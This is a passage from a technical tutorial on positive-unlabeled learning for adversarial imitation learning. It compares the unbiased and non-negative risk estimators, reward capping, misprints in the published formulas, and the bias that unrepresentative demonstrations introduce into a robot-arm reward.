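Even the correct η doesn't prevent the problem when data are limited. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so a network that can memorize the 50 demonstrations can raise their scores without raising the score of any rollout. The sample density ratio is infinite on the demonstration images. Kiryo and colleagues point out that if the model is flexible enough and the loss has no upper limit, the estimated risk can fall to minus infinity.

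Shortcuts have the same effect. Suppose the gripper is a different color in the demonstrations, and the discriminator uses this to score every demonstration near 1 and every rollout near 0. GAIL's loss then approaches zero, and further training can barely reduce it. In the PU risk, R_U⁻ also approaches zero, but the risk keeps falling because it subtracts η · R_P⁻, which grows without limit. The uncorrected PU loss therefore encourages the shortcut even more than GAIL's loss does. Treating rollouts as unlabeled doesn't by itself solve the problem that Xu and Denil set out to solve.

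The failure is at least easy to detect, because the estimated loss on failures, R_U⁻ − η · R_P⁻, becomes negative. Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative estimator responds when this happens. GAIL's loss can't be used to detect the problem in this way, because a discriminator that relies on a shortcut produces an ordinary value near zero.

Simple models can memorize much less, and PU learning can be surprisingly efficient with them. According to Kiryo and colleagues, the error in estimating the failures' part of the risk is of order η/√n_P + 1/√n_U with n_P positives and n_U unlabeled examples. With n_N labeled negatives, it is of order (1 − η)/√n_N. If η = 0.5 and there are 1,000 demonstration states and 100,000 rollout states, all independent, the first expression is 0.019, and a technician would have to label about 700 failures to match it. This is only a rough guide for the robot arm, because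 neighboring frames are far from independent and the comparison doesn't carry over to very flexible networks.

A bounded loss would also keep the risk from falling without limit. Kiryo and colleagues use the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)) for a positive, which never exceeds 1. But this loss is minimized by making a state's output as high as possible when η · r(s) is above one half and as low as possible when it is below, so the classifier can be accurate but its scores aren't probabilities. With the logistic loss, a state with η · r(s) = 0.6 gets a score of 0.6, so the reward can distinguish likely successes from near-certain ones.

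### Why the score needs a cap

The reward −log(1 − D(s)) is infinite at D(s) = 1. GAIL's ideal discriminator never reaches 1 on a state the agent visits, because r(s) is then finite, but the ideal PU discriminator reaches 1 on any state that is certain to be a success. In the example, this happens in every row with the correct η, so the reward must be capped even when the method works as intended.

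In practice the reward is large rather than infinite. When the raw score z is high, −log(1 − D) is nearly equal to z, so a state with a raw score of 15 gets a reward of about 15. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, D rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, and the program then takes the logarithm of zero. Computing the reward as log(1 + exp(z)) with a numerically stable routine avoids this error, but the reward can still grow without limit.

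The simplest remedy is to cap D before computing the reward. A cap of 0.99 limits the reward to 4.61, and a cap of 0.999 limits it to 6.91. However, all states where D exceeds the cap then get the same reward. Xu and Denil's printed algorithm has no cap and uses −log(1 − D) directly.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varying over 50 design choices, including a limit on the size of the reward. The limit brought only small gains for the reward −log(1 − D). This isn't direct evidence about the PU loss, because the experiment varied many other choices at once.

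Orsini and colleagues also found that the reward −log(1 − D) encourages long episodes, because it is never negative and each additional step adds to the agent's total. In tasks such as walking, where an episode ends if the robot falls, this reward did much better than the alternatives, largely because of this bias rather than good imitation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added an absorbing state, a technique that encourages episodes about as long as the demonstrations. If an episode ends when the arm lifts the banana, the same bias would discourage success, since the arm could collect more reward by holding the banana just below the required height, and a higher cap increases the reward available for each extra step there.

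### The same derivation for image generators

Guo and colleagues derive the same loss for generative adversarial networks. They divide generated images into high-quality and low-quality ones, and the class prior π is the fraction that are high-quality. Because high-quality images resemble real ones, Guo and colleagues replace the unknown density of high-quality generated images with the density of real images, p_data. The density of all generated images is then p_g = π · p_data + (1 − π) · p_gf, where p_gf is the density of the low-quality ones. The rest of the derivation is the same as above.

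Their theorem gives the best discriminator as

D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + ((1 − π)/π) · p_gf(x)].

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by π turns the denominator into p_g(x), so D(x) = π · p_data(x)/p_g(x), or η · r in the paper's notation. The paper gives only the longer form, which makes it harder to see how simple the result is and how directly the score depends on the assumed prior.

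A second theorem concerns the generator. With the best discriminator in place, they claim, training the generator amounts to minimizing

π log π + π · KL(p_data‖p_g) + (1 − π) · KL(p_gf‖p_g),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Inserting the best discriminator into its own objective gives this expression plus a constant, (1 − π) log(1 − π), which they leave out. The omission doesn't move the minimum. Both divergences are zero only at the end point described earlier, where every score equals the class prior.

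The theorem assumes that p_gf is a real density, which means that p_g(x) must be at least π · p_data(x) for every image. A new generator that produces mostly noise won't satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't cover it, just as it doesn't cover an agent that is in A 10% of the time when η is 0.5. An experiment on 64 × 64 cat images is consistent with this. Of four ways to set the prior, keeping it at 0.5 gave the worst images early in training and the best at the end. Guo and colleagues suggest that the true share of high-quality images was far below 0.5 at the start.

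The new loss also made training more stable on these images. The standard network's score (lower is better) varied between 19.3 and 95.3 at different points in training, while the PU version's stayed between 12.7 and 19.0. On cat images at 128 × 128 and 256 × 256, the standard network didn't converge, but the PU version did. These results are about image quality and don't show that the discriminator's scores would make a good reward.

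Guo and colleagues tested only image generation. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) call the imitation version PU-GAIL and credit it to Guo and colleagues. Xu and Denil had already published the method for imitation in 2019 as PUGAIL, with the prefix "nn" for the non-negative version.

Wang and colleagues tested PU-GAIL on three simulated walking and running tasks with a mix of good and poor demonstrations. It did about as well as its GAIL baseline, and sometimes worse. They expected this because PU-GAIL still treats every demonstration as positive. This is a hard test for the method because the poor demonstrations violate the assumption that lets p_E replace p_P.

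### Misprints in the published formulas

Equations 8 and 9 of Xu and Denil's conference paper are the place to start when implementing the loss. Equation 8 is the PU risk with a lower bound of −β on the failures' part. Equation 9 is the same expression with its sign reversed and divided by η. Without the lower bound, equation 9 is L_PU(D).

The corresponding line in Xu and Denil's 2019 preprint appears to swap two averages. The preprint uses the label 1 for the agent, so the failures' part should be the average of log D over the rollouts minus η times its average over the demonstrations. The printed line instead has the demonstrations' average minus η times the rollouts' average. It also takes the larger of this part and −β, although an objective to be maximized needs the smaller of the part and β. Maximizing the printed line would push states that only the agent visits toward the expert's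 end of the scale, without limit. The risk formula just above it is correct.

Guo and colleagues' paper has a similar error. Its final objective, which the discriminator should maximize, takes the larger of zero and the failures' part. The failures' part is normally negative in that form, so the result is zero and the generated images don't affect training. The paper's algorithm computes the risk correctly. The paper also has an error in its version of the identity, where one average is over low-quality images instead of real ones.

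Differing label conventions in software libraries are another possible source of error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern implementations, including the "imitation" library, label expert data as 1. If code keeps Ho and Ermon's convention, adding the middle term of L_PU requires replacing D with 1 − D in all three terms.

A small test catches most of these mistakes. Its inputs are demonstrations that all score 0.9 and 1,000 rollouts, of which 200 score 0.9 and 800 score 0.1, with η = 0.2. Correct code returns 0.105 for R and −0.53 for L_PU.

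## Choosing between the unbiased and the non-negative estimator

The PU risk is an average over every state that the expert and the agent could visit, so it has to be estimated from samples. The unbiased estimator (uPU) replaces each average in the risk with an average over the recorded demonstrations or rollouts. Its estimate of the failures' part of the risk can fall below zero, so the non-negative estimator (nnPU) sets a minimum of zero for that part.

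### What "unbiased" guarantees

For a discriminator that is already trained, the unbiased estimator gives the true risk on average over new samples of demonstrations and rollouts, though any single estimate may be too high or too low. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* adds that the estimator is consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true risk as both samples grow. A negative value is not always a fault, because if a discriminator makes almost no mistakes on failures, the true value is close to zero and an unbiased estimate will sometimes fall below zero.

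The unbiased estimator's guarantee applies to a discriminator chosen before seeing the data. Training instead searches for the discriminator with the lowest estimate on one sample, and that estimate is usually too low. The search is reliable only if the estimate is close to the true risk for every discriminator the model could become. Linear models with bounded weights meet this condition when there is enough data, and Kiryo and colleagues report that the unbiased estimator usually doesn't overfit with them. For a model that can represent any function, their error bounds don't shrink with more data.

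### A batch with an impossible loss

If the average loss for the label "negative" in a batch is 0.20 on the rollouts and 0.90 on the demonstrations, and η = 0.5, the estimated contribution of failures to the risk is 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.90 = −0.25.

With the logistic loss, these averages correspond to scores of about 0.18 for the rollouts and 0.59 for the demonstrations, if the scores within each group are equal. If half the rollouts were successes that looked like the demonstrations, they would also score about 0.59 and would alone add 0.45 to the rollouts' average loss, which is only 0.20. So either fewer than half of these rollouts are successes, or the network scores the demonstrations higher than other successes because it has memorized them.

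The estimate falls further when the model memorizes the demonstrations. If the demonstrations' scores rise to 0.99 and the rollouts' scores stay the same, the failures' part drops to 0.20 − 0.5 × 4.61 = −2.10.

The total risk can hide the problem at first. In the original batch, the successes' part is 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26, so the total is 0.01, which looks like excellent training. A training log should therefore record the failures' part separately.

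### The floor and the reversed step

The non-negative estimator of Kiryo and colleagues, with a small slack β, is

R̃(D) = η · R̂_P⁺ + max(−β, R̂_U⁻ − η · R̂_P⁻),

where the hats mark averages over a sample. With β = 0, the estimate for the example batch is 0.26 instead of 0.01.

The formula alone is a poor guide to training. Once the failures' part is below the floor, the maximum is constant and has no gradient. Only the first term still has an effect, and it keeps pushing the demonstrations' scores up. Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm therefore does something different:

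1. Shuffle the demonstrations and the unlabeled data and split them into batches.
2. For each batch, compute the failures' part, R̂_U⁻ − η · R̂_P⁻.
3. If it is at least −β, take an ordinary gradient step that lowers the whole PU risk.
4. If it is below −β, take a step that raises the failures' part, with the step size multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1.
5. Continue until training meets a stopping criterion.

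Step 4 leaves out the first term, η · R̂_P⁺. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) calls the step "defitting". The table gives the direction and strength of the push on the raw scores for the example batch.

| Update | Demonstrations | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | up, 0.50 | down, 0.18 |
| Gradient of the formula with the floor | up, 0.20 | none |
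| Reversed step, γ = 1 | down, 0.30 | up, 0.18 |

The slack β allows for noise in small batches. If the failures' part is 0.15 in one batch and −0.05 in the next, the average is a plausible 0.05, but the second batch triggers a reversed step with β = 0, though not with β = 0.1. A large enough β turns the method back into the unbiased estimator. For the sigmoid loss, which never exceeds 1, β = η is enough. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so no β is certain to be enough.

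With γ = 0, the algorithm skips any batch that breaks the bound. Kiryo and colleagues found that γ makes little difference with an optimizer such as Adam, which adapts its step sizes. *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) applies the same rule, with both β and γ, to predict misconduct by companies.

### What the floor costs and gains

The floor can only raise an estimate, so the non-negative estimator is biased and overstates the risk on average. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow, because the estimate of the failures' part becomes very unlikely to be negative. Suppose the true failures' part is 0.05, losses lie between 0 and 1, η is 0.5 and there are 100,000 independent rollout states. For a fixed discriminator, a bound like theirs limits the probability of a negative estimate to 37% with 50 independent demonstration states. With 1,000, the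 limit is below one in a hundred million.

The floor biases the estimate, but Kiryo and colleagues show that it reduces the mean squared error under certain conditions, including having far more unlabeled data than positives. Their proof assumes a loss whose penalties for the two labels always add up to 1, which is true of the sigmoid loss but not of GAIL's logistic loss.

The non-negative estimator is biased, but its estimated risk has a lower limit, so training can't reduce it forever by memorizing demonstrations. Kiryo and colleagues also bound the estimation error, which is the difference in true risk between the trained classifier and the best one the model could represent. This bound includes a measure of the model's flexibility and becomes useless if the model can fit anything, so Xu and Denil overstate its practical value when they describe it as holding even for complex models. Its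 flexibility terms are also twice as large as in the corresponding bound for the unbiased estimator, which Kiryo and colleagues attribute to the method of proof. The theory therefore doesn't settle which estimator is better for a large network.

### What the experiments found

Kiryo and colleagues trained a small network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the unbiased estimator, the training risk fell below zero, and the test risk started low but ended higher than that of ordinary PN learning with 50 labeled negatives. The non-negative estimator ended with the lowest test risk. With a linear model, the two PU estimators gave identical results.

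They then compared the methods on four larger problems. Each PU method had 1,000 labeled positives and used the whole training set as unlabeled data. PN learning had the same positives and a few hundred labeled negatives.

| Data | Training examples | η | Network | Negatives for PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 0.49 | 6 layers | about 270 |
| epsilon, numerical features | 400,000 | 0.50 | 6 layers | 250 |
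| 20News, newsgroup posts | 11,314 | 0.44 | 5 layers | about 400 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 0.40 | 13 layers, convolutional | about 560 |

All runs used the sigmoid loss, with β = 0 and γ = 1 for the non-negative method. Over ten random samples, the unbiased estimator overfitted on every dataset. The non-negative estimator prevented this, and it also beat PN learning on three datasets and matched it on 20News. Kiryo and colleagues plot the error rates but don't list them.

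They also tested the method with class priors up to 20% too low or too high. Priors that were too low generally hurt performance more, and on CIFAR-10 the best result came from a prior 20% too high. They attribute this to a higher prior making the method differ more from the unbiased estimator, which can outweigh the extra bias.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* trained ensembles of decision trees with both estimators. On CIFAR-10 with the logistic loss, the unbiased version had a training risk of −0.17 and a test error of 25%, while the non-negative version had a training risk of 0.00 and a test error of 21%. With a quadratic loss, the test error was 40% for the unbiased version and 16% for the non-negative one. The non-negative version clearly did better, but a training risk of zero alongside a 16–21% test error means that it was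 overfitting too.

*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a different result with neural networks. The unbiased estimator was more accurate than the non-negative one in 16 of 20 comparisons on five datasets. In one CIFAR-10 test, its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 83.7% for the non-negative estimator. One likely reason is that this test had about 24,000 labeled positives rather than 1,000, which are harder for a network to memorize.

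The choice also depends on the sampling setting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on single-sample data. They corrected the two-sample methods for this setting by adding the labeled positives back to each unlabeled batch. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 rows differ in which image classes count as positive.

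| Data | uPU | nnPU | uPU, repaired | nnPU, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first version | 80.2 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, second version | 66.2 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| ImageNette, larger photographs | 71.1 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 |

After the repair, the choice of estimator made much less difference. But the benchmark kept the best checkpoint from each run, which helps the unbiased estimator because that checkpoint can come from before the model overfits badly. An imitation system can't freeze its discriminator at the best checkpoint as easily, because the policy keeps producing new behavior to judge. The non-negative estimator is therefore the safer default with a neural discriminator and only a few dozen demonstrations.

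### The full training loop

Algorithm 1 in Xu and Denil's conference paper puts the non-negative estimator inside reinforcement learning. The inputs are the demonstrations, a policy, a replay buffer, and fixed values of η and β. Each pass through the loop does the following:

1. Draw a batch of demonstration states and a batch of transitions from the replay buffer. A transition consists of a state, the action the agent took there, and the next state.
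2. Compute the failures' part of the risk from the two batches.
3. If it is at least −β, take an ordinary step on the discriminator. Otherwise take a reversed step. There is no factor γ, which amounts to setting it to 1.
4. Give each transition the reward −log(1 − D(s)), where s is the next state.
5. Update the policy using the transitions and their rewards.

For the last step, Xu and Denil use D4PG, an *off-policy* learner, which can learn from the actions of earlier versions of the policy. The same replay buffer can therefore supply unlabeled states to the discriminator and experience to the policy. D4PG trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward that follows an action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with high predictions. The loop recomputes rewards for each batch, so old transitions get rewards from the current discriminator, but the critic's predictions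 still partly reflect rewards from earlier discriminators.

For the lifting task, 128 copies of the policy collected experience in parallel. The discriminator took only camera images as input, while the policy received measurements such as joint positions, which made its training faster and more stable. The discriminator's learning rate was a tenth of the policy's. Xu and Denil set β to 0 for all three imitation tasks and η to 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking blocks.

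The range of D4PG's critic may cap the reward. The critic could represent only discounted totals between 0 and 100, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. At D = 0.99, the reward is 4.61 per step, so the discounted total reaches 100 after about 25 steps, or a little over a second of robot time. Unless the code rescaled the reward, the critic couldn't distinguish between behaviors whose totals were above 100. Anyone who replaces D4PG should check whether the new learner has a similar limit.

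### What the guarantees no longer cover

The theory assumes independent data from a fixed population. A replay buffer violates both assumptions, and the demonstration frames aren't independent either. Each lifting episode lasts 400 steps, so 50 full-length demonstrations contain 20,000 frames, but for the bias calculation above, they are closer to 50 independent examples than to 20,000. Even a perfect estimate would describe the mixture of old and new policies in the buffer, which may differ a lot from the current policy's behavior.

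Kiryo and colleagues' theorems also assume a bounded loss, and their main experiments used one. Xu and Denil use the logistic loss, which is unbounded, so the theorems apply only if something else bounds the network's raw scores.

The most serious difference is that the policy reacts to the classifier. Suppose the discriminator overrates a kind of failure that makes up 1% of the rollouts, such as a hand hiding the banana from the camera. The mistake adds little to the average risk, but the policy earns a high reward for this failure, so after more training it might make up half the rollouts. A bound on the average error over past states doesn't limit the error over the states the policy chooses later. New examples of the failure enter the buffer and lower its score, but a large buffer of older behavior slows the correction.

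The reversed step raises the scores of the rollouts in the batch, including the failures. In reward learning, unlike in ordinary classification, this increases the agent's reward without any improvement in its behavior. If many batches break the bound, the policy learns from a reward that fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the task.

Xu and Denil suggest a similar explanation for the eventual decline in performance. The non-negative constraint worked for Kiryo and colleagues on static data with the correct class prior, whereas the robot system has several components that learn at once from changing data.

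### Later estimators

Several later methods avoid the negative estimate in other ways. Xie and colleagues argue that correcting the risk is too late, because a few demonstrations with very large losses can already have overwhelmed the rest of the estimate. Their *collective loss* instead corrects the average prediction. It uses −log D(s) for each positive, and for a batch of unlabeled examples it uses

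−log(1 − |m − η|),

where m is the batch's average score. In the example batch, m is 0.18 and η is 0.5, so this loss is about 0.39. It is zero when the average score equals η and can never be negative.

The collective loss was usually the most accurate method in Xie and colleagues' tests, though often by less than a percentage point. Its weakness for imitation is that the loss on unlabeled examples depends only on their average score, so it doesn't indicate which rollouts should score high. The network has to work this out from how closely they resemble the demonstrations. If the prior η is set to 0.5 when only 10% of rollouts are successes, the loss still pushes the average score up to 0.5, so some failures must get high scores. Xie and colleagues only tested errors in the prior of up to 10%, far smaller than this.

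*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removes the subtraction. Before each pass through the data, its method ranks the unlabeled examples by their loss for the label "negative", discards the top fraction η, and trains on the rest as negatives. This is nearly the same as the filter of Bahdanau and colleagues, and has the same weakness with high-scoring failures. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it reached 85.5% on the first version of CIFAR-10, the same as the repaired non-negative estimator. No algorithm in that benchmark was best in every test, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

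*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the floor with something smoother, meant to tolerate moderate errors in the class prior. *PUe* (2026) instead addresses bias in the sample of labeled positives by weighting them differently. Either could in principle replace the discriminator loss in Xu and Denil's loop, but the reported tests of both methods are on classification, where the classifier doesn't affect the data.

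### When successes are rare

Early in training, the agent may succeed in only 1% of its states. If η is correctly set to 0.01, the loss on successes has very little weight. A discriminator that scores every state 0.01 then has a risk of only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for the best constant score at η = 0.5. Learning to recognize success can lower the risk by at most 0.056, so training only weakly favors it, and the policy can't learn from a constant score.

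In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) address this with the *focal loss*, which reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. For a positive with score D, the loss at their recommended setting is −(1 − D)³ log D. Compared with −log D, this lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.0001 for a positive with a score of 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.68 for one with a score of 0.1. They use this loss in the non-negative estimator and keep the floor and the reversed step. Their printed algorithm lacks the minus sign that the reversed step needs, although the text describes the step correctly.

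The method was tested on 14 datasets with between 1% and 14% positives, of which only a random quarter were labeled. Performance was measured as the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a five-layer neural network, the unbiased estimator reached 0.53, the non-negative one 0.54 and the focal version 0.58. With boosted decision trees, they reached 0.77, 0.81 and 0.80, so the type of model mattered far more than the estimator. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms when positives are rare, the focal version with trees scored 0.52 and the non-negative version 0.43.

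These datasets are tabular, and the researchers did not tune the models, so the results don't show that neural networks would do this badly on robot images. The focal loss can also make a classifier overconfident or underconfident, as Zavitsanos and Paliouras note. That may not affect a yes-or-no decision, but any distortion of the score D also distorts the reward, −log(1 − D).

Rare successes cause this problem only if η follows the true success rate. With η fixed at 0.5, as in Xu and Denil's lifting task, the loss doesn't treat successes as rare. The problem is then that η is too high, which makes the reversed step run often. The focal loss doesn't correct for the high η.

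A constraint network can have the opposite imbalance. If 95% of rollout states are feasible and losses lie between 0 and 1, the infeasible states contribute at most 0.05 to the average loss. The estimator computes this contribution as the difference between two much larger numbers, and the sampling error from 1,000 independent demonstration states is on the order of 0.95/√1,000, or 0.03. The floor keeps the estimate from going negative, but it can't recover information about infeasible states that is lost in the noise.

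## Checking whether the demonstrations represent all acceptable behavior

The PU loss uses the demonstrations to represent all the successful states in the rollouts. If the agent succeeds in ways that the expert rarely shows, the discriminator scores those successes as failures, even with unlimited data and the correct class prior. This section covers only the case where every demonstration is good, because demonstrations that contain mistakes cause a different problem.

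### What SCAR requires

The substitution depends on SCAR, which *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls the most widely used constraint in PU learning and the most restrictive. In single-sample data, SCAR is about labeling. The *propensity score* e(s) is the probability that a positive example with features s carries a label, and SCAR holds if

e(s) = f for every positive s,

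where f is the label frequency. The technician who marked 300 of 400 successful grasps must have been equally likely to mark each of them.

In two-sample data, nobody picks positives out of the replay buffer, so SCAR is a condition on densities:

p_E(s) = p_P(s).

The demonstrations must have the same distribution as the successful states in the rollouts. Bekker and Davis show that the density of labeled examples is e(s)/f times the density of positives, where e(s) is the probability that a successful state s is labeled and f is the average of e(s) over successful states. The two densities therefore match exactly when e(s) is constant.

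This condition is hard for an expert to meet, because p_P describes the agent's successes, not everything a person would accept. An expert who demonstrates every method equally often still violates SCAR if the agent prefers one of them. p_P also shifts with each policy update while the demonstrations stay the same, so a set that is representative now may not be later. For safety constraints, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) states the condition as a requirement that the expert and the policy behave alike wherever the constraint allows.

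### Why experts break it

A person who steers the arm through 50 lifts will probably settle on one comfortable grasp. They will tend to put the banana where it is easy to reach, and move it if it lands against the edge of the tray. They seldom fumble, and may delete the recording when they do, so the demonstrations may never show the arm recovering a banana that has started to slip. The agent fumbles often, and recoveries may make up a large part of its successful states.

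Other kinds of PU data have similar biases. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, note that whether people report a drug's side effects may depend on their age or income. Bekker and Davis also describe the *probabilistic gap*, in which positives that look like negatives, such as diseases with few symptoms, are less likely to be labeled. Recoveries fit this pattern because a half-dropped banana looks much like a failed lift.

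Using several demonstrators may help, but only if their habits differ. Ten operators who all find the left-hand grasp easier would still produce a biased set. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) makes a comparable assumption about text, that each annotator marks only the statements that seem clearly worth checking and that the combined marks are a random sample of all such statements.

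### Two safe routes

Suppose the arm can safely carry the banana around either the left or the right side of an obstacle. The expert goes left 90% of the time, and the agent goes right 90% of the time. Every rollout is acceptable, so the correct class prior is η = 1.

On the right-hand route, the density ratio is r = 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the PU score η · r is also 0.11. A monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject nine out of ten rollouts, all of them acceptable. GAIL's score for the same route is 0.10, so the PU loss barely improves on it. With D capped at 0.99, the reward is 0.12 on the right and 4.61 on the left.

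The scores change as the agent responds to this reward.

| Agent's trips on the right | PU score, right | PU score, left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | none (η · r = 9) |
| 50% | 0.20 | none (η · r = 1.8) |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | none (η · r = 10) | 0.91 |

Both routes get the correct score only when the agent copies the expert's 90–10 split. The reward therefore pushes the agent to match the expert's habits, as GAIL's reward does, even though the PU loss was meant to reward any success.

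The same calculation works for any method that always succeeds. The method's PU score is its share of the demonstrations divided by its share of the successful rollouts, capped at 1. If recoveries make up 20% of the agent's successful states and 1% of the expert's, they score about 0.05.

These scores come from the PU risk without a floor. Adding the non-negative estimator's floor changes the result but doesn't fix it. With η = 1, scoring everything near 1 minimizes the floored risk, and this happens to be right because there are no failures. But suppose that 10% of the rollouts fail and the successes still split 90–10. The failures' part of the risk is then

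0.72 · (ℓ_right − ℓ_left) + 0.1 · ℓ_fail,

where ℓ is the loss −log(1 − D) for each kind of state. A high score on the left makes this negative almost regardless of how the failures score. If the left-hand route scores 0.995 and the right-hand route 0.99, the floored risk is about 0.005 whether the failures score 0 or 0.99. The data no longer determine the failures' score, and it depends on how training happens to proceed.

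### Correcting the bias with propensity scores

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) replaces SCAR with a weaker assumption, *selected at random* (SAR). Under SAR, the propensity e(s) may vary between positives, but only with their recorded features. SAR also fails if the operator avoided the right-hand route because of a person standing there whom the camera didn't show.

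With known propensities, the correction is simple. A labeled example with propensity e stands for 1/e positives, of which 1/e − 1 have no label and sit among the unlabeled data. So each labeled example counts 1/e times as a positive, and its loss as a negative gets the weight 1 − 1/e, which is below zero and cancels the wrong labels on its unlabeled counterparts:

R̂ = (1/n) · [ Σ_labeled ( (1/e) · ℓ⁺ + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ⁻ ) + Σ_unlabeled ℓ⁻ ].

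Here ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are an example's losses for the labels "positive" and "negative". This works because the ℓ⁻ terms cancel for positives. If a positive is labeled with probability e, the labeled cases contribute ℓ⁺ + (e − 1) · ℓ⁻ to its expected loss, and the unlabeled cases contribute (1 − e) · ℓ⁻. The sum is ℓ⁺, the correct loss for a positive.

Suppose the technician's 400 successes were 300 left-hand and 100 right-hand grasps, of which the technician marked 270 on the left and 30 on the right. The overall label frequency is 0.75, so a SCAR method counts each mark as 1.33 successes and estimates 360 successes on the left and 40 on the right. It therefore treats 60 good right-hand grasps as failures. Dividing the marked counts by the true propensities, 0.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right, gives the correct totals of 300 and 100.

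For two-sample data, the weight w(s) = p_P(s)/p_E(s) plays the role of 1/e(s) and multiplies both demonstration terms:

R = −η · E_expert[w · log D] + η · E_expert[w · log(1 − D)] − E_agent[log(1 − D)].

The best score is then η · w · r, which equals the true probability of success. In the two-route example, w is 0.11 for the left route and 9 for the right, and both score 1.

The weights make the estimate noisier. With 50 demonstrations, the five on the right carry 90% of the total weight, so the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of six demonstrations. Bekker and colleagues give an error bound that depends on the largest value of the loss but not on the propensities. The bound looks too optimistic, because an example with a propensity of 0.1 enters the sum with weights of 10 and −9. If the expert never goes right, weighting can't help, because there are no such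 demonstrations to weight. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) therefore require the propensity e(s) to be greater than 0 for practically all positives.

Errors in the estimated propensities also bias the result. For each positive, the bias is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the estimate. This term is −1 when the estimate is half the true value and 0.5 when it is double, so underestimating causes more bias. *PUe* estimates propensities with a neural network and puts normalized weights into an ordinary PU loss. To limit this bias, it uses regularization to stop the network from giving labeled examples propensities near 1 and unlabeled ones propensities near 0.

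### Why the same data can't reveal the propensities

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, put the difficulty in one equation:

Pr(labeled | s) = e(s) · Pr(positive | s).

The data show only how often examples are labeled. If 10% of the examples in a state are labeled, it could be that all the examples are positive and the expert rarely demonstrates them, or that only 10% are positive and all of those are labeled.

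The two-route data have the same ambiguity, because two accounts fit them equally well. In the true account, η is 1 and the expert prefers the left. In the other, SCAR holds, η is 0.11 and about 99% of the right-hand trips are failures. Both accounts predict exactly the same demonstrations and rollouts, so more data of the same kind would not help, and telling the accounts apart requires other information or an added assumption.

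Bekker and colleagues assume that a positive example's propensity, its chance of being labeled, depends on only a few known features. Dividing the data into groups with equal values of those features restores SCAR within each group. For the arm, each group could contain the examples in which the banana starts in a particular region of the tray. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) adds that each group must satisfy local certainty, which roughly means that it contains some region where every example is positive. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so Bekker and colleagues instead alternate between training a classifier and a propensity model, each using the other's latest estimates.

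Bekker and colleagues tested this method on eight datasets with four artificial yes-or-no features that controlled the labeling, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. It ranked significantly better than two SCAR methods and PN learning, though the test favored it because it was given the features that controlled the labeling. PN learning sometimes beat the SCAR methods. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method tries to classify the right number of examples as positive, so if it picks the wrong ones it produces both false positives and false negatives, while PN learning only misses positives. A PU reward could therefore do worse than GAIL when the demonstrations are biased enough.

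*Both functions have a simple form.* Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if e(s) and Pr(positive | s) are both logistic functions of the features, the data determine the two functions but not which is which. They resolve this by assuming that Pr(positive | s) has the larger coefficients. That may be reasonable for a medical questionnaire, but it is hard to justify for camera images.

*Clearer positives are more likely to have labels.* Under this assumption, the probabilistic gap, a classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled examples still ranks states correctly, though its scores are too low. The assumption fails in the two-route example, where the routes are equally good but have very different propensities.

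In Kumagai and colleagues' method, someone gives each labeled positive a confidence, which is the probability that an example with those features is positive. Dividing this confidence by Pr(labeled | s), which an ordinary classifier can estimate, gives the weight 1/e(s). Suppose the two-route example has 50 demonstrations and 950 rollouts, of which five demonstrations and 855 rollouts take the right-hand route. If an operator gives those five demonstrations a confidence of 1, each gets a weight of 172, so together they represent all 860 right-hand trips.

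The operator has to judge the whole kind of trip, not just the recorded one, because a successful demonstration on the right doesn't show that 860 similar trips succeeded. This judgment decides between the two accounts of the data. Kumagai and colleagues show that any ratings in the right order lead to the best possible ranking, so the operator's ratings don't need to be accurate probabilities. But their method learns only a ranking, so its scores would need calibration before they could be used in −log(1 − D).

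### Assuming separable classes instead

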